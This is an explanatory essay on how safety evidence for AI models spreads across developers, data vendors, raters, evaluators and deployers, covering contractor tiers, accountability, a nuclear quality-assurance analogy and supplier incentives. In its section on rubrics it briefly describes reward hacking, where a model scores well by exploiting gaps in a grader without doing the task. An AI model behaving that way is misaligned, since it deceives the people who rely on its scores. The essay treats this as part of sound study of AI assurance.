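# Safety assurance across layers of contractors in AI development

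## The firms and people who make and deploy an AI model

Safety assurance for an AI model is justified confidence that the model is safe enough for its use, based on evidence that others can check. AI companies rarely do all the work themselves, so this evidence is usually spread across several organisations. The company that trains a model, called the developer or the lab, buys data, human labour, simulated tasks and safety tests from other firms, and some of those firms hire contractors of their own. People then often use the finished model through a product run by a different company, called the deployer. Together, these organisations make up the AI supply chain. Upstream means closer to the first inputs, such as raw data, and downstream means closer to the end user.

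Claude Fable 5.1, a language model that the US developer Anthropic released in 2026, is a convenient example to follow through the chain of firms and people because Anthropic published a long system card (a report on how it built and tested the model). Where the card leaves gaps, this section draws on other firms' practices.

### From raw data to a trained model

The first product in the chain is data. Anthropic pretrained Fable 5.1 on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, after cleaning and filtering the data. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text and acquires most of its knowledge. The main choice affecting safety in this phase is what data to leave out. If a vendor supplies a private dataset, the vendor has made part of that choice before the developer receives the data.

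Much of the later data comes from data work, in which people write, label, rank or check what goes into training and testing. For *You Could Be Next*, an article in The Verge and New York Magazine, the journalist Josh Dzieza (2026) spoke with more than 30 of these workers. Some write questions that a user might ask and then the ideal reply. Others describe video clips in great detail. A former online tutor listened to minute-long recordings at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped talking. Companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired the thousands of people who gave ChatGPT its fluency by writing sample answers and grading the model's own. Sample answers also show a model when to refuse and how to treat a user in distress. The people who write the instructions for this work are therefore setting safety policy, and the workers decide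 the cases that the instructions don't cover.

Grading is a separate job, because developers use human ratings as a training signal. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. A common method assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, a rater is equally likely to pick either answer. If A scores three points higher, about 95 raters in 100 would pick it. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score well, so the model will tend to do more of whatever the raters liked, for good reasons or bad. Dzieza reports that chatbots trained on such grades learned to sound intelligent, yet people still couldn't rely on them for useful work.

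Anthropic hires workers through what it calls data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection means choosing between answers, and adversarial testing means trying to provoke bad behaviour. The card's paragraph on these workers does not name the platforms or explain how they select raters or check their judgement on safety questions. The contract standards it mentions concern fair pay and safe workplaces.

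Human ratings stopped limiting training on software tasks early on, because a computer can check whether code runs. With reinforcement learning, a model can try a programming task repeatedly while an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The simulated task is called a training environment, and the program, model or checklist that scores each attempt is called the grader.

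Office work has no such automatic check, so AI companies pay professionals to write one. At Mercor, a US company that sells training data, groups of lawyers, bankers or consultants play the staff of an invented firm. In one of Dzieza's examples, the firm is a mining company deciding whether to enter the data-centre business, and the group produces a hundred or more e-mails, slide decks and forecasts. A second team uses this material to find requests on which a model working inside the invented firm fails. It then writes a rubric (a checklist for scoring answers) and a "golden output" (the ideal answer). References to a "Management Consulting World No. 133" suggest that Mercor has built a great many of these invented firms.

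Whoever writes a rubric decides what the model gets credit for. If a rubric for a financial forecast doesn't check where the figures came from, a forecast with invented figures can get full marks. A model that learns to score well by exploiting such a gap, without doing the task, is reward hacking. The developer may have bought the task from a vendor with the gap already in the rubric.

### Testing, fine-tuning and deployment

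Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested what the model could do and how it behaved. It ran most of the tests in-house but also brought in outside evaluators, whose findings informed its assessment of the risks and its decision to launch. One contractor, Frontier Design Group, took part in an exercise that paired five biologists with specialists in language models and gave them 16 hours to devise ways of resisting engineered pathogens. The exercise tested whether generalists with a model could match the world's leading experts. Dyno Therapeutics worked with Anthropic on two tests of biological sequence design and prediction, one of which compared the model with 57 human participants.

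An outside tester may help choose which dangers to look for and how hard to look, but the developer chooses which version of the model to hand over. In most of the human-run biology and chemistry tests, participants used an earlier snapshot without the safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it means that the tested version differed from the version on sale, and that someone had to judge the first a fair substitute for the second.

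After a model is released, another company may fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change what it does, for instance to make it write in a law firm's style or answer questions about one bank's products. The customer can do this itself or pay a specialist, and either can buy the data from the same kind of vendor that supplied the developer. The developer ran its safety tests on the model before this change, so someone has to decide whether to repeat them.

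The deployer puts the model to use and writes the standing instructions that the model receives before any user input. It also decides which files and tools the model can reach, which users get access and what happens when something goes wrong. These choices can matter as much as the training. For example, Anthropic sells one set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under two names. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and computer security. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

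Several companies can stand between a developer and a user. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records that IBM has built models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, into the platform its consultants use to serve clients. It also records that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accessed OpenAI's models through a licence for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In an arrangement like ByteDance's, the developer deals with the cloud company, which deals with the firm whose product people use.

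### Tiers and types of contractor

A supplier's tier is the number of contracts between it and the buyer. A tier-one supplier has a contract with the buyer, a tier-two supplier has a contract with a tier-one supplier, and so on. The same firm can therefore be in different tiers for different buyers. For a bank that uses IBM's platform, IBM is tier one and OpenAI is tier two. A data vendor that works for OpenAI is tier three, and a recruiter that finds workers for the vendor is tier four. The bank will know IBM well, may have read OpenAI's published documents, and has probably never heard of the vendor or the recruiter.

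A worker whom Dzieza calls Katya was at the far end of such a chain. She was an out-of-work content marketer when she clicked on a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting jobs from a company named Crossing Hurdles. The link led to a page belonging to Mercor, where an AI interviewer named Melvin was to question her on camera. She closed the tab. Some weeks later, still unemployed, she accepted an invitation to apply to Mercor. She talked to Melvin, signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. Mercor put her in a chat channel where hundreds of people were already writing prompts, ideal replies and scoring checklists. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

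Her managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and she never learned whose model she was training or what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started and was over within the week. Her next job from Mercor was to rate what looked like real conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising English. The offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later.

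If Mercor sold Katya's work directly to the client, Mercor was tier one, and any recruiter that Mercor paid to find her was tier two. Katya had no way to tell how many companies were between her and the client. Projects carry codenames, and Dzieza found that workers who discover the customer's identity are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets them say only that they provide expertise in some field "to improve models for a top AI lab". This secrecy protects a developer's plans from its rivals, but it also reduces safety, because a worker who notices something wrong with a task can report it to a supervisor at the vendor but not to anyone at the company that will train on the result.

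Data-work contractors are broadly either outsourcing firms or crowdwork platforms, according to *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies. Outsourcing firms such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama typically employ or contract workers and deliver a service to the client. Platforms such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI draw on large pools of online workers, who work as independent contractors by the project or task. On a pay-per-task platform, a worker may earn nothing if the client rejects the result.

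An outsourcing firm with a standing staff can, in principle, train the same people for months and later ask them why they labelled something as they did. A platform can find a tax lawyer or a virologist within days, but the group disperses when the project ends. The distinction is blurry. Silva classifies Mercor as a platform, yet the workers in Dzieza's article had hourly rates, human supervisors and software that timed them to the second, an arrangement that closely resembled employment without the job security. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge and three similar companies as "labor middlemen".

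### How large the network is

No public register lists which contractors work for which AI companies. Silva searched media reports, trade union statements and company publications and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 companies for data work. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. These figures add up to 48, so many of the 30 must serve more than one of the five. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, although much of the labour takes place in poorer countries. The true number of vendors is probably higher, as Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Silva's study also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which Dzieza names as past or present clients of Mercor. The business database Crunchbase lists almost 500 companies that collect or label data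 for AI.

In November 2026, Cen and colleagues published a much wider map of relationships between organisations. They started from 36 large model developers and ran Google searches on each one for every month from November 2022 to October 2026, combining the developer's name with words such as "partnership", "agreement", "investment" and "licensing". A program downloaded the resulting pages, and a language model processed each page twice and extracted every relationship it found between two organisations, with its type, its direction and the supporting passage. More than 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 organisations. After the researchers dropped names that appeared fewer than three times and merged repeated reports from the same month, 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links remained.

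The recorded links seem to be mostly sound. The researchers compared a random sample of 50 with the original pages, and 45 were right in every detail they checked. In four cases they could not check the source, and in one the program had listed an established relationship as proposed. This check cannot detect missing links, and a good many must be missing. Private deals leave no public document, and the searches ran in English, only from San Francisco, and often could not reach pages behind a paywall. About 80 per cent of the links, counted month by month, each rest on a single document, which may be a press release whose issuer has an incentive to flatter.

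The map's gaps limit what it can show about contractors. Coverage is densest around the big developers, where the search began, and thins out with distance from them. The search terms fit deals that companies like to announce, and few companies announce that they have subcontracted a labelling job. The map includes only organisations, so Katya could not appear on it, and a small recruiter would appear only if the search results mentioned it at least three times on one page or once on each of several pages. The map is good evidence that the chain includes many organisations, but it can't establish how many layers of subcontractors there are.

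"Chain" is a loose word for the relationships between these organisations. Cen and colleagues treat the organisations as points and draw an arrow from each supplier to each customer. In a true chain the arrows would all run one way, but in their data many firms are both supplier and customer, and some paths lead back to where they began. For example, users' conversations with a chatbot can return upstream as training data for the next model.

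AI companies are also linked through ownership and supply contracts, so when one customer buys a stake in a data supplier, another may change suppliers. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49 per cent stake. Scale AI was then preparing training data for Google, one of Meta's competitors, while Google's cloud business has a $10 billion contract to supply Meta. Silva reports that Google soon announced it would leave Scale AI, reportedly to keep its plans and data away from Meta, and that Google's business had been worth about a fifth of Scale AI's revenue.

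Cloud companies sell data work as well as buying it. Amazon has run the platform Mechanical Turk since 2005 and now lets its cloud customers send tasks to a workforce it describes as more than 500,000 contractors. Google invested in the data company Labelbox in 2019, took a seat on its board, and offers its human evaluation services inside Google's own AI development tools. A small developer that rents computing power from one of these companies can hire raters through the same account. The cloud company is then the developer's tier-one supplier of computing power and its intermediary for labour, while the firm that finds and manages the raters may be one tier further away.

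## Responsibility, accountability, liability and assurance

Responsibility, accountability, liability and assurance mean different things, though people often use the words interchangeably after an AI product harms someone. In a supply chain, each can fall to a different party or to nobody.

Responsibility concerns who brought about an outcome. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out the standard view that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Responsibility can also mean a duty to do something in the future, as when a manager is responsible for checking next week's labels.

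*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) treats accountability as an arrangement in which one party explains its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, which judges the explanation and may impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and a firm can be liable even if it did nothing wrong. Assurance is justified confidence in a system's safety. It depends only on the evidence for that safety, not on who is at fault or has to pay.

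Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that answers nurses' questions about drug doses. The chatbot's maker has paid a contractor to check 2,000 answers against a reference book. The contractor's supervisor is behind schedule and marks the last 500 correct without reading them. One is wrong, and a patient receives too much of a drug. The supervisor is responsible, and she is accountable to her manager, who asks only whether she finished on time. A court might hold the hospital liable. The hospital was confident in the chatbot but had no assurance, because a quarter of the evidence was invented. If the 500 unread answers had all been right, nobody would have been harmed or owed money, but the hospital would still have had no assurance.

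### Many hands

In that example one person clearly did wrong, but often there is no such person. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual responses were to blame whoever was at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility and preferred to keep examining each individual's responsibility.

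The familiar excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails under that examination because it would also clear the replacement, and the replacement's replacement, until nobody was responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can't plead ignorance when a crew skips a step if she should have known such mistakes were likely, for instance because she rewarded speed, even if she didn't foresee that particular mistake. By the same reasoning, a developer that gives a data vendor one weekend to finish a large job can't excuse itself by saying it didn't expect careless labels.

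Thompson concedes that after every individual has received a fair share of the blame, the harm can still be larger than anything those individuals did. He proposes appointing people in advance to watch how the organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, where its structure is likely to cause failures. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because much inside knowledge comes from friendships with the people they oversee.

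A company can appoint such an overseer for its own staff, but in a chain of companies nobody has that authority unless a contract or a law creates it. Cobbe and colleagues point out that each firm in an AI supply chain keeps control of its own component and sells others the use of it, so typically no one controls the whole. A reviewer of their paper for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that it may be impossible even to tell which combination of firms caused a given output.

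In most institutions, an important judgement passes through several people, and one can catch another's mistake. Singhal (2026) observes in *The Conscience Fallacy* that training instead merges many people's judgements into one set of weights. A skewed guideline for ranking answers then affects every deployment at once, unless a later check catches it.

### How far a firm can see

A firm generally knows whom it deals with, and perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm can't see who else is involved. A company that uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service can probably see as far as OpenAI. OpenAI's data vendor is beyond the company's horizon, and the vendor can't see the company either.

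A risk assessment requires knowing both how a model was made and what other people will do with it. The developer often doesn't know how the model will be used, and the user doesn't know how it was made, so perhaps no firm can do the assessment properly. A supplier that doesn't know who will later want an explanation also doesn't know which records to keep. Cobbe and colleagues suggest ways for firms to learn more about their supply chain, such as requiring cloud companies to find out who their customers are and what they intend, but they admit that this reveals only one or two more steps. Their paper is a conceptual analysis, mostly of models sold as cloud services, and it doesn't measure how much of the chain real firms know about.

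People also define their own responsibilities narrowly. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 AI practitioners from universities, open-source projects and eight companies. Nearly all acknowledged that AI could do harm, and nearly all thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, usually someone outside their own team.

Whom participants held responsible depended on where they worked in the supply chain. One engineer far upstream compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer used it to make gun barrels, saying "I didn't make the gun." Another engineer, who had built translation demonstrations from open-source parts, didn't take full responsibility for the parts because others had written them. Nor did he take full responsibility for biased translations, because he expected the next engineer to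 know about bias and the client to bear the final responsibility. The technical lead of a firm making virtual-reality products for defence customers worked close to the end user, and was glad that programme managers stood between him and the customers. One participant had no working hours set aside for questions of responsibility. A user-experience researcher who talked to customers said that filling in the ethics assessment was not his role, although he thought he might do it better than the software engineers who often did.

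Companies commonly passed the leftover ethics work to contractors because it could take a surprising amount of time. The people answering the safety questions could then be those who knew the least about the system and had the least power to change it.

The interviews also contain exceptions, such as companies that cancelled contracts on ethical grounds. One woman's team had an order to track garment workers by video. She watched the footage, saw shifts running from six in the morning to nine at night, and was uneasy. The team neglected the project until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus conclude that the engineers could see harm clearly once they stepped outside their role. The researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts, and the interviews predate ChatGPT, so this evidence can't show how common these attitudes are now. The interviews also record what people thought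 their job was and don't show that their systems were less safe.

### A harm without a broken contract

Suppose a developer wants its model to give better advice on food and exercise, and buys ranked answers from a data vendor. The vendor's guideline writer tells labellers to prefer specific diet plans to vague ones and to mark down any plan that would endanger a healthy adult. The labellers follow the guideline, which does not cover minors. Another firm fine-tunes the model for a fitness app and meets its specification, which covers tone, length and accuracy. The app company then runs a launch test of 1,000 conversations, all written as if by adults, and the app passes. A few weeks later, a 14-year-old gives her age, asks how to lose weight fast, follows the app's plan and ends up in hospital.

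Several parties can cause a harm even if all of them kept their contracts. If any one of the guideline writer, the developer, the fine-tuner and the app company would have prevented the harm by thinking about minors, then each party's omission is a cause. The parties then differ only in what they knew and what they were free to do.

The labellers have the best excuse, because they were paid to apply the guideline and any who noticed the gap could have told only a supervisor. The guideline writer's excuse depends on whether anyone had explained what the rankings were for. The fine-tuner could have asked what the earlier training covered. The app company has the weakest excuse, because it knew that teenagers download fitness apps, chose the test questions and decided to launch. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge,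 control and capacity to prevent harm. By that standard, the app company is the most responsible, and the developer, which ordered the rankings and trained on them, is probably second.

This largely settles who was to blame but doesn't explain why four organisations missed the same thing. No contract required anyone to ask who would use the app. The app company could have asked the developer whether the rankings covered minors, but the developer could have answered only if the vendor had supplied its guideline with the rankings. Proof that a supplier delivered what its customer ordered is not evidence that the customer ordered the right thing.

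### Why assurance may weaken with each tier

The worry about long supply chains can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Assurance of the whole system needs evidence about its inputs.
2. Whoever did the work holds that evidence.
3. Firms see only their direct contract partners.
4. Contracts seldom carry the evidence onward.

Assurance weakens with each tier between the work and the firm that relies on it. As a hypothetical example, if each handover preserved 80 per cent of the relevant evidence and nobody replaced the rest, about half would remain after three handovers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Small losses at each handover can therefore become large over a long chain. A model at the end of such a chain may still be safe, but the firm has weaker grounds for believing that it is.

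Evidence about the inputs to an AI model can never replace tests of the finished model. Users care about how the model behaves, and a good test can catch a flaw whether it came from the data, the grader or the fine-tuning. It can also catch a flaw that arises only when sound components are combined, which wouldn't appear in any supplier's paperwork. The tester doesn't have to trust any supplier. Good inputs also don't guarantee a good model, since training can produce behaviour that none of the contributors expected. Someone could object, for these same reasons, that testing the finished model is enough.

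But a test covers only a small sample of possible conversations. If 1,000 conversations drawn at random from real use produce no failures, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95 per cent of such samples. For an app with 100,000 conversations a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures daily. The app company's sample was also not random. It contained no minors, so it gave almost no information about them. The missing line in the guideline would have suggested what to test. Inspecting the data also has limits, as researchers have found that training data can pass on traits that a person reading the data would not notice.

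A final test can't provide enough assurance for a system with open-ended uses, because nobody can test every situation. For a narrow tool with a few thousand possible inputs, a thorough final test might be enough.

The evidence needed to assess a risk introduced by suppliers may not exist. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why a user may be unaware of a risk that built up earlier in the chain. A supplier may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial reasons. It may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several firms' components, in which case no supplier ever had the evidence. Buyers can still get some evidence from the product itself. For example, a developer that buys labelled data can have a second group relabel a sample and count the disagreements. However, it cannot recover the reasoning behind the labels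 from the labels alone, including the instructions and the questions that labellers asked.

**Premise 3** is false if taken literally, because Cobbe and colleagues allow that firms may see two steps along the supply chain. Large buyers may see further, because they can make disclosure a condition of the contract. Amazon, Google and Meta have refused to name their annotation suppliers, but this shows only that the public can't see those suppliers. The companies may know their own chains well. The premise is most plausible for a small deployer that buys a model on standard terms and has no power to ask for more.

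**Premise 4** has the least direct evidence, because few of these contracts are public. Some evidence suggests it is right. Mercor's workers are not allowed to tell even colleagues who the client is, and the contract standards that Anthropic describes for data work concern pay and workplaces. Still, "seldom" is an empirical claim that nobody seems to have tested. The premise is also the easiest to make false, since firms can write different contracts.

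Specialist contractors can be safer than in-house staff. A firm that only tests models for biological dangers will employ better biologists than most developers can, and it learns from each client's mistakes. Its staff may also find it easier to report bad news because they didn't build the model. Keeping work in-house doesn't remove the problem of many hands, which Thompson first described within government. Dividing software into separate modules may also make it safer. Studies that Widder and Nafus cite suggest that modular programs may need fewer repairs and be easier to fix, though the results are mixed and some researchers blame errors on the connections between modules.

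The objection is correct about safety, though the four premises don't establish how often specialists do better. It doesn't refute the conclusion about assurance. A buyer that receives only a finished product has trouble telling an excellent specialist from a mediocre one, so hiring a specialist can make a model safer while giving the buyer weaker grounds for believing that it is safe. Safety and assurance improve together only if the specialist also delivers evidence of how it did the work.

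### Delegating the work and keeping the responsibility

*Appendix B to Part 50* of Title 10 of the US federal regulations (10 CFR 50), in place since 1970, covers the parts of a nuclear plant that prevent accidents or limit their effects. A company that applies for or holds a licence may delegate quality assurance work to contractors, agents or consultants, but it "shall retain responsibility for the quality assurance program". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Checklist for Evaluating Acceptance of Quality Assurance Elements* indicates that an applicant delegating major parts of the programme has to describe how it still exercises responsibility, including how closely its managers supervise the work and what qualifications they have.

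Appendix B applies this principle through duties that bear on each of the four premises. Purchasing documents must include safety requirements, whether the buyer is the licensee or one of its subcontractors. A flow-down clause is a contract term that obliges a supplier to pass requirements on to its own suppliers. Suppliers provide objective evidence of quality, and for material and equipment the documents must be at the plant before anyone installs or uses the item. The licensee or its delegate periodically assesses how well contractors control quality. Inspectors can't check their own work, and the people in charge of quality assurance need enough independence from cost and schedule to raise problems.

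The rule also counts against the proposal to test only the end product. If inspecting a finished item is impossible or disadvantageous, the licensee must monitor the methods, equipment and people that produce it. If neither is adequate alone, the licensee must do both. Welding, for example, counts as a special process, which qualified workers must carry out using qualified procedures. Ranking answers for a model is like welding in that the quality of the work is hard to judge from the result.

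The fitness case differs from the nuclear case in two important ways. A nuclear plant has a licensee, so everyone knows who remains responsible, whereas the fitness developer and the app company could each plausibly claim that the other should be. A nuclear part also keeps a serial or heat number that links it to its records, while a ranked answer leaves no identifiable part in the finished model.

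Such rules are also expensive, and the nuclear industry is reconsidering this one. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed letting licensees choose a different quality assurance framework, partly to allow a more flexible supply chain. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, the streamlined alternative would remove the regulator's oversight of suppliers and vendors. More would then depend on the licensee's own checks. Appendix B shows that a regulator can write these duties down, but it doesn't show how well suppliers comply.

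### Where a supplier's evidence goes

Supplier documents provide assurance only if someone explains why they support the conclusion. An assurance case gives this explanation in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence and assumptions to each, until a sceptical reader can check every step.

For the fitness app, the main claim might be that the app is safe for users aged 13 and over who ask about diet. One smaller claim is that the app refuses to give dangerous plans to minors, and the evidence is a launch test that includes minors. Another is that training did not reward such plans. For this the app company needs the data vendor's evidence: the guideline, a sample of ranked answers addressed to teenagers, how often two labellers agreed on them, and the name of whoever checked them. It also needs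 the developer to confirm that it trained on this version of the data. If the vendor subcontracted the labelling, the subcontractor's records support the vendor's claim.

A reader of the case would then check whether each item of evidence is relevant to the claim it is meant to support. High agreement between labellers, for instance, shows that they applied the guideline consistently but not that the guideline was right, so a child-health specialist would have to review the guideline separately. Safety is a property of the whole system, a point Singhal takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, so a supplier's evidence can support a smaller claim but can't establish the main one.

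Writing the case before launch would probably have exposed the gap. Once the main claim specified users aged 13 and over, someone would have had to support it with evidence about minors, and there was none. The company could then have asked for new rankings, run more tests or restricted the app to adults. If the vendor had refused to release its guideline because it was a trade secret, an independent auditor could have read it in confidence and signed a statement of what it covered. The app company would have had to trust the auditor, but that is better than trusting a supplier it had never heard of.

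## Hidden effort: why suppliers may skimp on safety, and what contracts and audits do about it

The supervisor who marked 500 drug-dose answers correct without reading them saved herself hours of work. The hospital carried the risk and couldn't see what she had done. Economists call this problem moral hazard. One party decides how much care to take, and another, who can't observe that decision, bears much of the loss from carelessness. The term comes from insurance. A homeowner with fire insurance has less reason to prevent fires, and the insurer can't observe how careful the homeowner is.

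With moral hazard, the order may be good, but the supplier does less than it agreed to without telling its customer. The fitness app, by contrast, failed because the orders were wrong, even though every firm in that chain delivered what its customer had ordered.

A supplier's results often don't reveal its effort, so a buyer may need to watch the effort itself. Luck can hide carelessness, and even careful checkers make mistakes. By the time a flaw appears in a trained model, the developer may have combined several vendors' work and not know whose caused it.

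### Paying for what can be counted

Paying for measured results can make this worse, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed for jobs with more than one part. Suppose a worker divides her attention between quantity and quality. Her employer sees only an imperfect measure of each and pays her a base wage plus a bonus rate, α₁ for measured quantity and α₂ for measured quality. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the best contract makes the following as large as possible:

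B − C − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

B is the value of the work to the employer and C is the cost of the worker's effort. The last term is the cost of making her pay uncertain. It grows with her dislike of risk, r, and with the size of the measurement errors, σ₁² and σ₂². The employer can't choose the worker's effort directly, because the worker divides her attention however suits her best under the contract.

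If quality is almost impossible to measure, σ₂² is very large and any serious bonus for quality costs too much, so α₂ has to be close to zero. A bonus for quantity then draws the worker's attention away from quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities competing with it for attention become harder to measure. The best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure output well and the worker would respond to a bonus for it.

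Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and to teach what the tests covered instead. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers to the state test to improve her own rating.

Ranking a chatbot's answers has the same structure. Suppose a rater can judge 60 answers an hour at a glance, or 30 if she reads them properly and catches the dangerous ones. At 20 cents an answer, careful reading cuts her pay from $12 an hour to $6. A flat wage of $12 an hour removes that penalty, but it also gives her no reason to work quickly, so it works only if she will do a decent job without a bonus. A vendor that sells rankings at a fixed price per answer faces the same choice as a rater paid per answer, however it pays its staff.

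Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer can put easily measured tasks in one job with strong bonuses and hard-to-measure tasks in another with weak ones. A data vendor could pay writers by the piece and have salaried reviewers check for safety. The employer can also limit what else people do with their time, which is easier with employees than with contractors. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when parts of the job are hard to measure. By that reasoning, safety review is among the last things a developer should buy by the piece. However, the evidence comes from electronics sales, and the theory doesn't account for the specialist skill that may make an outside reviewer worth having.

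### When a supplier has to police its own suppliers

A tier-one supplier that subcontracts must meet the buyer's requirements in its own work and ensure that its subcontractors meet them too. Wilhelm, Blome and colleagues (2016), in *Sustainability in multi-tier supply chains*, call this the double agency role. From three detailed case studies of environmental and social standards, they conclude that buyers should reward the two tasks separately and find out more about what happens at tier two. Whether a supplier enforced the standards among its subcontractors depended partly on its resources, on how the buyer used its power, and on whether the buyer's purchasing and sustainability staff had the same goals. If purchasing staff push for low prices while sustainability staff push for standards, the supplier will probably put price first, because purchasing staff place the orders.

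Some buyers don't try to manage their suppliers' suppliers. In a separate study of seven supply chains, Wilhelm, Blome and colleagues (2016) sorted buyers' approaches into four types and named one "don't bother".

An example with invented numbers shows why distance matters. Careful work costs a supplier $4 a task. If the supplier skips it, there is a 20 per cent chance that the buyer finds out and ends the contract, which would cost the supplier $30. Skipping the work saves $4 but has an expected cost of 0.20 × $30 = $6, so the supplier is better off doing it.

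If the work moves one tier further out, to a subcontractor, only half of the failures that the buyer would have caught still reach the buyer, because the firm in the middle fixes some, hides others and can't trace the rest. The subcontractor's chance of losing the work falls to 10 per cent and its expected loss to $3. Care still costs $4, so it no longer pays. This is true even if the subcontractor's staff are as honest as those at tier one.

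| Supplier's tier | Chance of detection | Expected loss from skipping care | Loss needed to make care pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | $6.00 | more than $20 |
| Two | 10% | $3.00 | more than $40 |
| Three | 5% | $1.50 | more than $80 |

Care pays when the chance of detection times the loss exceeds the cost of care. With a loss of $30 and a cost of $4, the chance has to be above about 13 per cent. The result at tier two is therefore easily reversed. If 70 per cent of failures got through to the buyer instead of half, the subcontractor's expected loss would be $4.20 and care would barely pay. If the buyer checked harder and caught 30 per cent of skipped work at tier one, the expected loss would be $4.50 at tier two, but still only $2.25 at tier three.

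Short projects weaken the incentive to take care even at tier one. If only $15 remains on the contract, the expected loss from skipping safety work is $3, and a direct supplier will skip it too. Katya's first project for Mercor stopped two days after she started. Unreliable detection also weakens the incentive. If the buyer wrongly blames a careful supplier 8 per cent of the time, care lowers the risk of losing the contract by 12 percentage points instead of 20, which is worth $3.60.

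The middle firm can restore the subcontractor's incentive to take care if it has a reason to. If its checks raise the subcontractor's chance of losing the work from 10 to 15 per cent, the expected loss from skimping rises to $4.50 and care pays again. If the buyer ends the middle firm's contract whenever a subcontractor's failure comes to light, and that contract is also worth $30, the middle firm stands to lose $3 a task and will spend $1 on checking to avoid it. If the buyer penalizes only the subcontractor, the middle firm has no such reason to check. Even a middle firm that checks well may prefer to fix what it finds without telling the buyer, since reporting one subcontractor's failure invites questions about the others.

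### A model of who invests in safety

The $30 in the illustration is arbitrary. A real firm's loss from neglecting safety depends on its competitors, its customers and who pays after an accident. Tsoy (2026) analyses this in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* for a two-tier chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build it into their products. His example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the basic version of the analysis, only the agencies suffer when this happens, through fines or lost reputation.

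The provider first decides how much safety data to collect and train on. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider before deciding how much safety data of its own to add. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. Every player maximises profit and knows what happened at the earlier stages.

An agency's accident costs fall as safety data accumulates. The cost per unit sold is b/N^β, where b is the size of the cost that more data could reduce and β measures how quickly it falls. N is the effective amount of data, k + n^ρ, where k is the number of the agency's own examples and n is the number of the provider's. The exponent ρ is less than one because the provider's general data suits a particular business less well. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples count as much as 100 of the agency's own.

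Tsoy finds that each agency has a target amount of effective data and tops up whatever the provider supplies. Suppose the target is 500 units. If the provider collects 10,000 examples, which amount to 100 units of effective data, the agency adds 400. If the provider collects 90,000, which amount to 300 units, the agency adds 200. The customer gets an equally safe chatbot either way. More work by the provider makes the product safer only once the provider's data exceeds 500 units, when the agency no longer adds its own.

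Competition raises the target above the level that would maximise the industry's joint profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from its rivals. Under Tsoy's formulas, the target is about one and a half times that level with five agencies, β equal to 1 and products halfway between unrelated and identical. But competition also shrinks profits, which leaves less money at stake in each agency's safety decisions. Adding more agencies lowers the target.

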